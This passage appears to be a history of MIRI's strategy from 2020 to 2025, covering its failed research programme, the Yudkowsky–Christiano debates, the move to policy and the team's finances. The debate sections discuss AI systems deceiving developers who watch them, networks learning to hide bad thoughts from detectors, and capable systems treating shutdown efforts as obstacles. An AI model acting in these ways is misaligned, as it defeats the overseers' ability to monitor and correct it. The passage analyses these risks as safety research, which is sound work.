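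Soares's statement covered only the secret research that had excited him most, the attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. By "largely failed" he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, not that anyone had proved the idea impossible. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and some staff stayed on the project to try to rescue it. MIRI wrote that progress had been limited across the directions it began in 2017, but did not separately assess the smaller ones, such as the experiments on particular alignment problems.

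He was also unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might simply be very hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. If MIRI made avoidable mistakes, a better-run team could succeed with the same plan. A new team would need much more time if the problem is very hard, and a different idea if the theory is wrong. The public record counts slightly against bad execution, since MIRI hired more engineers expecting the research to go faster, and progress was still too slow. But new staff take time to become useful, and an institute can hire good engineers and still manage them badly.

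The deadline made this uncertainty less important to Soares. The same rate of progress can justify either continuing or stopping, depending on how far away AGI is. A hypothetical team that has completed a tenth of the necessary work in three years needs another 27 at the same pace, so it would finish in time if AGI is 40 years away but not if it is 15 years away. Soares said the pace was only part of the reason he had lost hope, so his statement supports the explanation that MIRI ran out of time but doesn't show that this was the only cause.

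The deadline also justified leaving the project only if MIRI had something better to do, and it did not yet have a replacement. Soares said its leaders were regrouping and searching for plans that might still work. MIRI might house several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry some ideas from the 2017 programme into later work. He thought that trying to rescue the old project would delay this search. He was therefore betting that MIRI could find a better plan, even though in the same statement he was pessimistic about nearly every plan others had proposed.

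That pessimism is important evidence about MIRI's motives, because it shows that its leaders had not come to agree with the empirical researchers. They wrote that their disappointment with their own project had not made other approaches look any better, and that whatever MIRI did next was unlikely to resemble the research popular elsewhere. MIRI was not short of money either, so if competition from empirical work influenced its leaders at this point, it was not by persuading them or by reducing their funding.

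Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others moved to different experiments while the attempt to rescue the programme continued.

### Agent foundations after the failure

In a short summary for forum readers, MIRI said that the directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That judgment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued.

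The year's other output supports this. Demski described one of his 2020 papers, a revised argument against causal decision theory, as a fairly large result. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* on treating approximation algorithms in a Bayesian way. One of the drafts that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016 was on the same subject. Not all of MIRI's researchers were working on replacements for deep learning. Evan Hubinger spent much of the year on a survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which covered the main ideas for aligning systems based on machine learning.

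Still, the failure was bad news for agent foundations. MIRI hoped that clearer ideas about agency would lead developers to kinds of AI that people could understand, and the 2017 programme was its own most direct attempt to build the foundations for such AI. Without it, the theorists depended more on others to apply their ideas to AI design, while the leading AI companies continued to build on gradient descent. MIRI did not make this argument in 2020, but it would help explain how its leaders could lose hope that the theory would be useful without finding any fault in the theorems.

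### What remains unknown

MIRI (2024) recalled that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. This account gives some idea of how far the institute retreated, but does not describe what its engineers had built. The first-hand accounts by Taylor and Demski describe what it was like to work under secrecy, but do not explain the algorithms.

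Unless the people involved publish the technical work, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three possible causes was the real one, or whether secrecy protected anything. The research might contain ideas that would have helped others build more capable AI, in which case MIRI was right to be careful, or it might contain little that anyone could use. The project's failure doesn't show which is true, because a method that is useless for alignment can still suggest a way to make AI more powerful.

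A careful account of a failed attempt can help the next person who has the same idea. Soares expected in 2018 that some researchers would waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew, and he considered this a drawback of waiting to publish. He was thinking mainly of discoveries, but researchers can also waste time repeating failed approaches. Anyone who now sets out to replace gradient descent with something more transparent knows that MIRI tried for about three years and lost hope, but doesn't know which approaches to avoid.

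## The arguments of 2021 and 2022 between MIRI and empirically minded researchers

After giving up on the 2017 programme, MIRI's leaders spent much of their time arguing with other alignment researchers in public. In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of written debates with Richard Ngo on Discord, with Soares as moderator. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and others joined later. MIRI published the complete channels with very little editing, so they record how the participants argued as well as what they concluded. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last of these Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, came out in March 2022 and covers why a system's alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than its abilities.

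Yudkowsky then wrote "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), which gave 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. MIRI later republished a revised version. Christiano (2022) replied that June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

Christiano is an awkward representative of the empirical side because his work at the Alignment Research Center was mostly theory. He proposed algorithms and looked for cases in which they would fail. But like the experimenters, he expected people to learn a great deal about alignment from AI systems as the systems improved. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that many alignment projects avoided the key difficulties, and that some of the highest-level questions would need careful reasoning because experiments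 would not settle them in time.

### Whether weaker systems can teach people about stronger ones

Soares and Dewey had touched on this question in 2017, when they disagreed about how early builders would notice serious flaws. Yudkowsky's fuller argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned system that is capable enough will kill everyone, so nobody can learn from that failure and try again.
2. Developers must therefore train and test on weaker systems, which are safe even if misaligned.
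3. A much more capable system has new options and new ways of thinking, so it will have alignment problems that the weaker ones did not show.
4. Its abilities will survive the change, but whatever kept it aligned probably won't.
5. Developers can't reliably foresee the new problems or find them by looking inside the system.
6. So good behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence of good behaviour in stronger ones.

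Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", but he accused Yudkowsky of moving from this to the different claim that experiments before that try can't teach anything. The charge is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that people could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. Yudkowsky doubted that this information would be about the problems that kill people, so his argument depends on steps 3 to 5.

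Yudkowsky's main example for step 3 was deception. A system might behave well because it has worked out that its developers are watching, and he expected this only in very capable systems. He guessed that deception would be about the median alignment problem of superintelligence in order of appearance, which would mean that about half of these problems would first appear after systems had started deceiving their developers.

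Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance. He also thought that deception's potential to hide other problems didn't change the overall odds of success. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of solving deception and, if they do, a 60% chance of solving everything else. Their overall chance of success is 30%. If they fail to solve deception, the other problems stay hidden, but they would have failed anyway. This argument holds only if developers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly think they have, they'll study the remaining problems using a system that is misleading them, and the 60% will be too high.

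Christiano objected more broadly that developers plan to train a system continuously as it gradually becomes more intelligent, rather than train a weak system and then jump to a very strong one. At each stage, he argued, its good behaviour only needs to generalise to a slightly more intelligent version. He also doubted that capable systems could pretend to be weak while waiting for a chance to act, since training rewards impressive results and would select against any system that held back.

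Soares did not think gradual training would help, because he expected a system to gain many of its abilities in some other way, as humans got most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks long after evolution had built their brains. In Soares (2022), *A central AI alignment problem*, he used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities suddenly start to work across many new areas and its alignment does not keep up. He later compared a developer in this position to someone who scans the brains of mammals as they evolve. This observer understands hunger and vision well and plans to correct the animals' drives once they are clever enough, but then some primates invent language and abstract mathematics, and the observer can no longer make sense of the scans.

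Christiano wanted to know what such a system would be computing. He had considered several ways a system might gain abilities outside training, such as learning by trial and error once in use, or reasoning through longer chains of logic. Some raised real problems, but none seemed fatal to his approach. Shah thought a sharp left turn unlikely, while Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20% chance of being right.

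For step 4, Yudkowsky argued that training fixes false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system with a slightly wrong goal can score perfectly on every training example and still behave differently elsewhere. His evidence was again birth control and evolution, the only outside process known to have produced general intelligence. Christiano preferred the analogy of animal breeding, because developers can steer training deliberately. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. But he thought the breeding might well fail at abilities far beyond those of current humans, which is where Yudkowsky's worry begins. The analogy is a good reason to expect alignment to last longer than Yudkowsky feared, though not indefinitely.

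They also disagreed about step 5. Yudkowsky warned that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano agreed that interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, was hard, but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident about a field he knew little about.

Much of this depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If progress is smooth, each generation of systems is a fair test of methods for the next one, but an abrupt jump would leave researchers no chance to try again if their methods failed the most important test. This is why Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many of their debates on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought people essentially had the technology for AGI already, in systems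 like the language model GPT-3, and would scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would very quickly be able to save or destroy the world.

### Whether AI could do the alignment research

Christiano expected AI systems to help with alignment before they became catastrophically dangerous. They would suggest ideas, point out problems and propose fixes, though their contributions would be small at first. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that alignment could still go unsolved, since AI might be no better at solving it than people are.

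Yudkowsky did not think safe systems would be useful enough. He believed that whoever first built AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he said he didn't advocate, was to destroy all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He thought a system too weak to be dangerous could not carry out a pivotal act, and that any system able to do so would need to be what he called a "consequentialist", one that searches through possible futures and picks actions that lead to those it scores highly.

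Soares explained the danger by comparing such a system's plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target in all conditions, the laser has to refocus in fog and redirect its beam around mirrors. People who try to shut the system down or change its goals are obstacles to the plan, as fog and mirrors are to the laser. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create, and Yudkowsky thought this was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

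Ngo doubted that this idea of consequentialism helped much in predicting how such systems would behave. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again, Ngo said Yudkowsky had made a related mistake about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself smarter. Ngo expected narrower systems, trained on limited tasks, to outperform people in many kinds of scientific research. Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He thought aligned systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, including better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger.

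Somebody would still have to check the AI's research. Yudkowsky thought people could not judge a plan that depends on facts they don't know. Christiano replied that in nearly every field of research and development, it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. He is clearly right about mathematical proofs, but alignment proposals are harder to check. In these debates, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares could not agree on which proposals addressed the alignment problem, even though they had all thought about it for years. An AI system that produced many more proposals would not help much unless it could also settle such disagreements.

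### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement that events could settle within a few years. They forecast whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal-winning scores. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano (2022) published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained how he would change his mind.

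They measured the stakes in bits of credit. One bit means that the winner gave the actual result twice the probability that the loser did:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the IMO. The IMO certified Google's result, according to Axios's *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), but OpenAI had not entered officially. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that three former medallists gave its proofs 35 points out of 42. Christiano later confirmed that the forecast had come true.

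Still, both men had thought the result unlikely. A reader of Christiano's post set up a prediction market on the question, and another trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%. At that price, the market's forecast scored about 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's, a larger margin than his over Christiano.

Christiano had written that an AI gold medal at the IMO might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. The systems that won gold in 2025 missed the hardest problem, which he had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* pointed out that earlier systems had come close to this level. The result came sooner than Christiano expected, but the improvement just before it looks fairly gradual.

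The forecast therefore gives some support to MIRI's belief that time was short, and less to its belief that AI would improve abruptly. It is not direct evidence about whether an AI stays aligned when it becomes much more capable. Christiano had said in advance that he was testing little more than his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find better questions to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends, and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano also thought the $10 trillion model unlikely before people had faced the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the world ended.

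### Predictions and the core difficulty

Christiano argued that if the previous 20 years had given Yudkowsky good evidence for his intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to use them to predict something better than people who did not share them. Christiano offered to bet on any question Yudkowsky chose, or to pick some himself. Failing that, he wanted more careful arguments. He compared their disagreement to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Both may have excellent intuitions from years of proving similar theorems, but they should settle the disagreement by looking for a proof.

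Ngo made a similar complaint in a comment on Christiano's reply. Yudkowsky had told him several times how hard it was to explain the ideas behind his own pessimism. Ngo thought that anyone who understood those ideas well enough to be so confident would find them easier to explain. He suggested that people who shared Yudkowsky's intuitions work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

Yudkowsky did keep track of evidence during his debates with Christiano in the autumn of 2021. He counted one new result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Another result, EfficientZero, was a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play. If the reports were true, it seemed to him to refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But Yudkowsky had trouble finding out how much play an earlier program would have needed, so even with a published number, it was unclear whether progress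 had been smooth.

The larger obstacle was that Yudkowsky's most important claims concern what happens after AI becomes dangerous. Soares was exasperated by people who planned to wait and see whether language models had unusual trouble with ethical questions. He insisted that his model did not predict such trouble, or much more advance evidence. If two theories assign the same probability to everything people will see before AI becomes dangerous, those observations can't favour either one. Soares's theory could therefore be true even if Christiano had no way to test it. It also can't gain support from the success of other predictions, so its supporters have to rely on arguments, which many readers did not find precise enough.

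Soares had a request of his own. He wanted researchers to work on how to aim a very capable system at any chosen goal and keep it aimed there through a sharp left turn. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), went through other people's proposals to see which ones tried. Some of his verdicts were:

| Proposal | How it would help | Soares's verdict |
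|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | A truthful system could say whether it was planning to deceive people | Nobody knows how to keep a system aimed even at making diamonds, and truth is a harder target |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Christiano's group) | A second system learns to report what the first one knows | The first may suddenly develop concepts that the second can't follow |
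| AI services (Eric Drexler) | Many narrow systems replace a single general one | Either they are too weak to matter, or one of them contains the whole problem |
| Interpretability (Neel Nanda) | Researchers learn to read a network's thinking | Well worth doing, but most researchers aim too low |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | If different minds form the same concepts, people can find theirs in an AI | Aimed at the right problem, but probably based on a false hypothesis |

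He presented most of these as imaginary conversations and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals. Truthful AI, for example, had never been offered as a way around the central difficulties.

Stuart Armstrong, the former MIRI research associate, entered the exchange having concluded after many years that philosophy and mathematics had "(temporarily?) run their course" on the problem he cared about. He thought practical experiments were now necessary and would lead to new theory. In one experiment, an image classifier learned from pictures of faces in which the expression always matched a word written on the picture. It was then given unlabelled pictures in which the two did not match, such as a smiling face with the word SAD. Armstrong wanted the classifier to detect that its labels could refer to either the face or the word, and to consider both possibilities. He reported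 that such work had given his group a much better understanding of how a system's goals should change when its model of the world does.

This was close to a claim of deconfusion by experiment, which Soares did not accept. He thought it was a good idea for AI systems to ask about ambiguous examples, but he learned little from the experiment about how to aim an AGI at anything. Both sides had the same goal and judged research by whether it improved understanding, but they disagreed about whether a small classifier was similar enough to an AGI for the experiment to do so.

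Christiano thought he had already engaged with the core difficulty. He said his group's report on eliciting latent knowledge described at least ten obstacles as serious as the technical ones in "AGI Ruin", about half of them the same. But he found the sharp left turn too vague to work on. He wanted an example of a system whose thinking would defeat a particular proposal, so that he could try to repair the proposal. Wentworth objected that making a vague difficulty precise may be the hardest part of the work, and that a researcher who tackles only difficulties that are already precise will keep missing it.

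Wentworth's objection is close to MIRI's original case for agent foundations. It's a reasonable defence of working on vague problems but a weaker reason to dismiss other people's plans, because nobody can show that a plan fails to solve a problem without saying fairly precisely what the problem is.

### Lost hope in one approach without trust in the others

By September 2021, Yudkowsky considered the situation "incredibly grim" and had no research idea that seemed likely to change it. He thought success would take what he called a miracle, a development that his view of the world did not predict. He still suggested preparing for one, partly by building the capacity to run large machine learning experiments on alignment behind closed doors. He was not opposed to experiments as such, but thought most of the ones people were doing had little to do with the real problem.

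Yudkowsky complained in "AGI Ruin" that researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. Christiano agreed that people drifted towards tractable problems, but he was much more confident that ordinary research methods would eventually work.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew different lessons from MIRI's failures. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down, and he took this as a sign of how deep the difficulty was. Christiano thought it was "not much evidence", because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. If so, MIRI's failure is a poor reason for others to give up on the same question, and its retreat is not proof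 that agent foundations could not have worked.

Soares counted Kosoy and Garrabrant among the few people trying to tackle the hard problems, and he did not think the agenda had aimed at the wrong target. But he expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, work like theirs would need a century before people understood minds well enough to align them. This is the clearest support in these exchanges for the explanation that the research was too slow for the time remaining.

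Soares also wondered what would happen if fifty people tried such work instead of the current three to six. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a century's work would take between 6 and 12 years, roughly the time MIRI's staff expected to have. Research rarely speeds up that predictably, and Soares was hoping that one of the fifty would have a lucky breakthrough. Still, his estimate suggests that the shortage of people was almost as important as the shortage of time. He thought most newcomers to alignment went into research that missed the point. This supports the explanation that other kinds of work drew recruits away, even though their methods did not persuade MIRI's leaders. But MIRI was not trying to expand its agent foundations team in these years either. Its leaders wanted people who could produce promising new ideas, and found them very rare.

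In July 2022, Soares wrote that the chance to get AI companies to agree not to race had passed by late 2015 and that global coordination was not achievable, though he encouraged people to prove him wrong. MIRI's leaders had therefore lost most of their hope in research before they saw the opportunity in policy that they turned to in 2023.

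## The 2024 turn to policy and the end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about alignment research, but until about 2023 they had much more hope in it than in an international agreement to stop AI development, which seemed extremely hard to reach and enforce. Then they lost more of their hope in research and became more hopeful about governments. In response, MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was putting policy and communications ahead of research, and in June it parted with the Agent Foundations team. The new priorities did not require parting with the team, and MIRI gave somewhat different reasons for the two decisions.

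### Why MIRI put policy first

MIRI reported that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI already thought AGI might be close, but these staff now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no new algorithms. Though MIRI did not say so explicitly, this was probably bad news for agent foundations in particular, because developers who can reach AGI by enlarging their existing systems are less likely to wait for theorists to develop better ideas about agency.

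In MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. Most of them said less than ten years, but one said 52, which raised the mean to 14.6. Soares had guessed in 2022 that work like Garrabrant's would need a century at its old pace, so almost nobody in the poll expected there to be nearly enough time for it.

The reception of MIRI's warnings also surprised its leaders. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. According to Harlan Stewart, who had just joined MIRI's communications team, it prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI thought public warnings by Geoffrey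 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had been pivotal. Bourgon was one of sixteen people at Schumer's forum that December.

All of this was much stronger evidence that people would listen than that they would act. MIRI still thought policy was unlikely to succeed, but it could nevertheless come to look more promising than research. Suppose, with invented figures, that MIRI's leaders had first given research a 3% chance of preventing disaster and policy 0.5%, and then changed these to 1% and 2%. Policy would now come first, but neither change alone would have put it ahead. MIRI published no such figures, but it did name both changes as reasons. The new opening in policy was therefore probably part of why MIRI changed course, and not only a fallback after research failed.

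MIRI wanted the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. As a fallback, it proposed an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided they had to. Bourgon thought this groundwork could be useful even if politicians were not yet persuaded, since a serious but survivable AI disaster might persuade them. MIRI's charitable status somewhat limited its policy work, so it also cooperated with organisations that were freer to campaign.

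### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, a senior hire who managed MIRI's research programme, accepted in her note to the January update that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought its longer-term advantage lay in research. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical staff and do more technical work that regulators could use, such as finding measurements on which to base safety standards. She thought it could also use its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks. She expected government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies to need stronger technical arguments, ideally with empirical support, more than philosophical arguments written for the public. She also expected more from influencing companies and building agreement among researchers than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years.

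Readers of the update raised a related worry. One welcomed the change but wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to outreach. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research group could influence policy. MIRI largely dealt with this by hiring new people, but hiring could not give it an established reputation in Washington.

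MIRI adopted part of Thiergart's proposal. By April 2024 it was setting up a Technical Governance Team under her management. Peter Barnett was the only other researcher, and MIRI planned to expand the team to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Stewart said the team would research the technical side of regulation, including the limits of the safety policies that AI companies had written for themselves. This was the kind of research Thiergart had called for in support of regulation, rather than a new programme of alignment experiments.

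MIRI did not object to others running such experiments. It had helped to set up a shared office for groups including Redwood Research, an empirical alignment organisation, and often advised researchers and engineers to apply there if they did not fit its own "far more unusual and constrained research niches". Some people who wanted to work at MIRI may have followed this advice into empirical research. This is a little evidence that empirical work drew recruits away, though MIRI would probably not have hired them.

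### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In January MIRI still said it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team, partly to communicate its results better. Stewart repeated in April that MIRI was supporting various technical research programmes. The future of agent foundations was probably already in doubt. Abram Demski later wrote that dealing with the decision process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

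In May 2024, MIRI closed a different research project, the Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2024). Announced in November 2021, the project had offered more than $1 million for a set of written examples that could train AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI had hoped the money would attract someone able to run the project without much supervision, because its leaders' limited time was holding back many of its plans. It found no such person. Machine learning had also advanced in the meantime, so a data set that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful in 2024.

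MIRI ended a mathematics project and a machine learning project within about two months, so it was not cutting mathematics to make room for machine learning. In both cases, its leaders thought the work was too slow for such a fast-moving field.

In its June newsletter, MIRI attributed the Agent Foundations team's departure to Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism about results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI also called some of the team's work "stellar", but people usually write kindly about departing colleagues, so the praise is weak evidence. Demski's own account is more informative. He said several people inside and outside MIRI told him he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing. Some of his colleagues evidently still thought agent foundations was a good use of his time, even though MIRI would no longer pay for it.

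Demski's word, "eliminated", is probably more accurate than MIRI's phrase "parting ways", which suggests a mutual choice. The leaders had lost interest, and the researchers lost their jobs. But both descriptions fit a long negotiation in which the team took part without having the final say.

The leaders also considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's "fiscal sponsorship". MIRI did not describe what the different focus would have been, though it may have included the theoretical work for regulators that Thiergart had suggested. Under fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives donations for a project and handles its administration, while the project raises its own money and chooses its own work. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. MIRI decided that separation made the most sense but did not explain why it rejected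 the alternatives.

One outsider at first thought the closure was a very bad idea and drafted an open letter against it. They argued that this kind of theory might be critical, and that the field should keep people ready for a time when AI systems could speed up such research. After talking to the team, the outsider changed their mind and never published the letter. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could set its own agenda and control its own budget, which seemed healthier to them than the team staying at an institute "not hopeful about their work". Another reader thought both sides might gain, because MIRI could be more controversial without harming the researchers, and the researchers might attract donors opposed to MIRI's politics.

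These are good arguments for independence, but they depend on the team finding a new home and funding. It had neither when MIRI made the announcement, and Demski had still not secured funding more than a month after losing his job.

MIRI gave a broader explanation in its update at the end of 2024, writing that alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. That judgement included empirical research. If MIRI's leaders had closed the team because they had come to favor the empirical approach, they would have been more hopeful about it.

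A reader of the June newsletter asked for a full review of what had gone right and wrong in agent foundations. The employee who called the team a "slam dunk" in the 2025 fundraiser's comments also thought projects at MIRI had a chance of success only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owned them. This may help explain the closure, because the team had depended on the support of two senior people who had both turned to other things.

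### What a pause would be for

The reader who asked why MIRI would not sponsor research during a halt could understand why theory no longer fitted a campaigning organisation. But the reader found it puzzling that MIRI would refuse even to handle the team's money, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something.

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications team, replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and expected to support more. He said it was open to both alignment work and other projects, whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one, if it found something promising that suited it or that nobody else seemed likely to do. But MIRI's leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Bensinger himself thought it was better for the work to exist than not.

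His answer goes beyond the newsletter's because it implies that the leaders had considered what agent foundations might achieve during a pause and still weren't hopeful enough. But he was describing other people's views, and their "aggregate hope" could have been low because they thought a pause was very unlikely, even if they had fair hopes for the research during one.

According to a note to the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They saw this as the main use of a pause. So besides thinking that AGI would arrive too soon for agent foundations, they doubted that any alignment research by people of today's abilities was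 the right way forward.

That only partly resolves the puzzle. As the same reader pointed out, the smarter researchers would presumably want to inherit as much useful work as possible. A commenter on the January update had argued that work on copying minds should begin before a pause, because a real pause might be short or fragile and would then be wasted if nobody was ready. The argument applies equally to agent foundations, since people can rebuild the field from nothing in a century but not in five years.

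Another critic wanted MIRI to maximise a product:

progress on alignment = length of the delay × useful research per year

On this account, a delay has no value unless someone uses it for research. Suppose closing the team lets MIRI campaign better and makes the expected delay 10% longer. If the team had been doing 5% of the world's useful research and all of that work stopped, total progress would still rise, because 1.10 × 0.95 is about 1.05. If the team had been doing a third, total progress would fall by more than a quarter, because 1.10 × 0.67 is about 0.74.

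MIRI's own view of the field points to the larger share, since Soares had counted only three to six people doing the kind of work he wanted more of, and losing even a few of them would matter a lot. But the team's members planned to continue their work elsewhere, so this count overstates the loss. The field lost only the research that job hunting, fundraising and the lack of a shared institution kept them from doing, which nobody has measured.

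### Whether MIRI ran short of money

MIRI's accounts allow a fairly good test of whether lack of money explains the closure. From 2019 to 2023, MIRI's annual spending ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020). It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had covered its needs while it scaled back its research. The table, in millions of dollars, uses MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

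| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.58 | 5.10 | 3.25 | 1.76 |
| Outreach | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Administration and fundraising | 1.59 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| Total spending | 5.36 | 7.08 | 6.48 | 7.66 |
| New donations and grants | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.29 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 23.76 | 19.66 | 15.24 | 12.37 |

MIRI was funding its work mainly from past donations. New donations and grants covered about a sixth of its spending in 2023 and less than a tenth in 2024. Its net assets fell by almost $10 million in the two years before the closure, from $29.6 million at the end of 2021.

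MIRI still began 2024 with enough money for almost three years at the previous year's rate of spending, more than its target of two. Donors had restricted nearly half of this money, but mostly by limiting when MIRI could use it, and some became available every year. So MIRI could afford to pay its theorists in June 2024.

MIRI did have some reason to be careful. Earlier that year, it had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by December, and it was planning a fundraiser. It avoided the shortfall because share prices rose and it spent less than expected. It then postponed the fundraiser, projecting spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and year-end reserves of $16 million. The auditors later put spending at about $6.5 million and net assets at $15.2 million.

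Suppose the team cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess. Keeping it for the second half of 2024 would have cost another $500,000 and left MIRI with about $14.7 million. That would still have covered 2.1 years of spending at about $7 million a year. The team would have had to cost considerably more to push MIRI below its target that year, though keeping it for longer would have made the next fundraiser more urgent.

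MIRI spent $986,000 less on research salaries in 2024 than in 2023 and $1.02 million more on outreach salaries, and its total salary bill rose slightly. If MIRI had needed to save money, it would not have hired so many new people while letting others go. It moved money from research to outreach because its leaders preferred outreach.

The move away from theory was probably larger than the table suggests, because MIRI also counts most of its governance work as research. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the research programme as technical work "in service of AI governance goals". All three publications it names concern AI policy or testing AI systems for regulators. As late as July 2026, the notes to MIRI's audited accounts still described its work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

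MIRI also declined to become the team's fiscal sponsor. This would have cost it very little, since the team would have raised its own money and MIRI would have supplied mainly administration and the use of its charitable status. MIRI did not say why it refused. It had complained in May that its leaders had too little time for all its plans, and an affiliated team might have taken up more of that time. It may also have wanted to avoid seeming to endorse research it had little hope for.

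MIRI later accepted a similar arrangement for a single former member of the team. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, recommended $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research programme. MIRI and another charity were each to receive half on the programme's behalf. At the end of 2025 MIRI held about $193,000 that it could spend only on this programme. So it had no general objection to handling money for agent foundations research, and its reasons in June 2024 probably concerned the team or the proposed arrangement.

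Money did affect the decision indirectly. MIRI had to pay for its new strategy from shrinking reserves, and it didn't know whether the donors who had supported its mathematics would support a political campaign. Spending on theory left less for work its leaders thought more likely to succeed. That was also true in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI kept the team at its existing size, but by 2024 the leaders had something else they wanted to fund.

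### MIRI's policy and communication work since 2024

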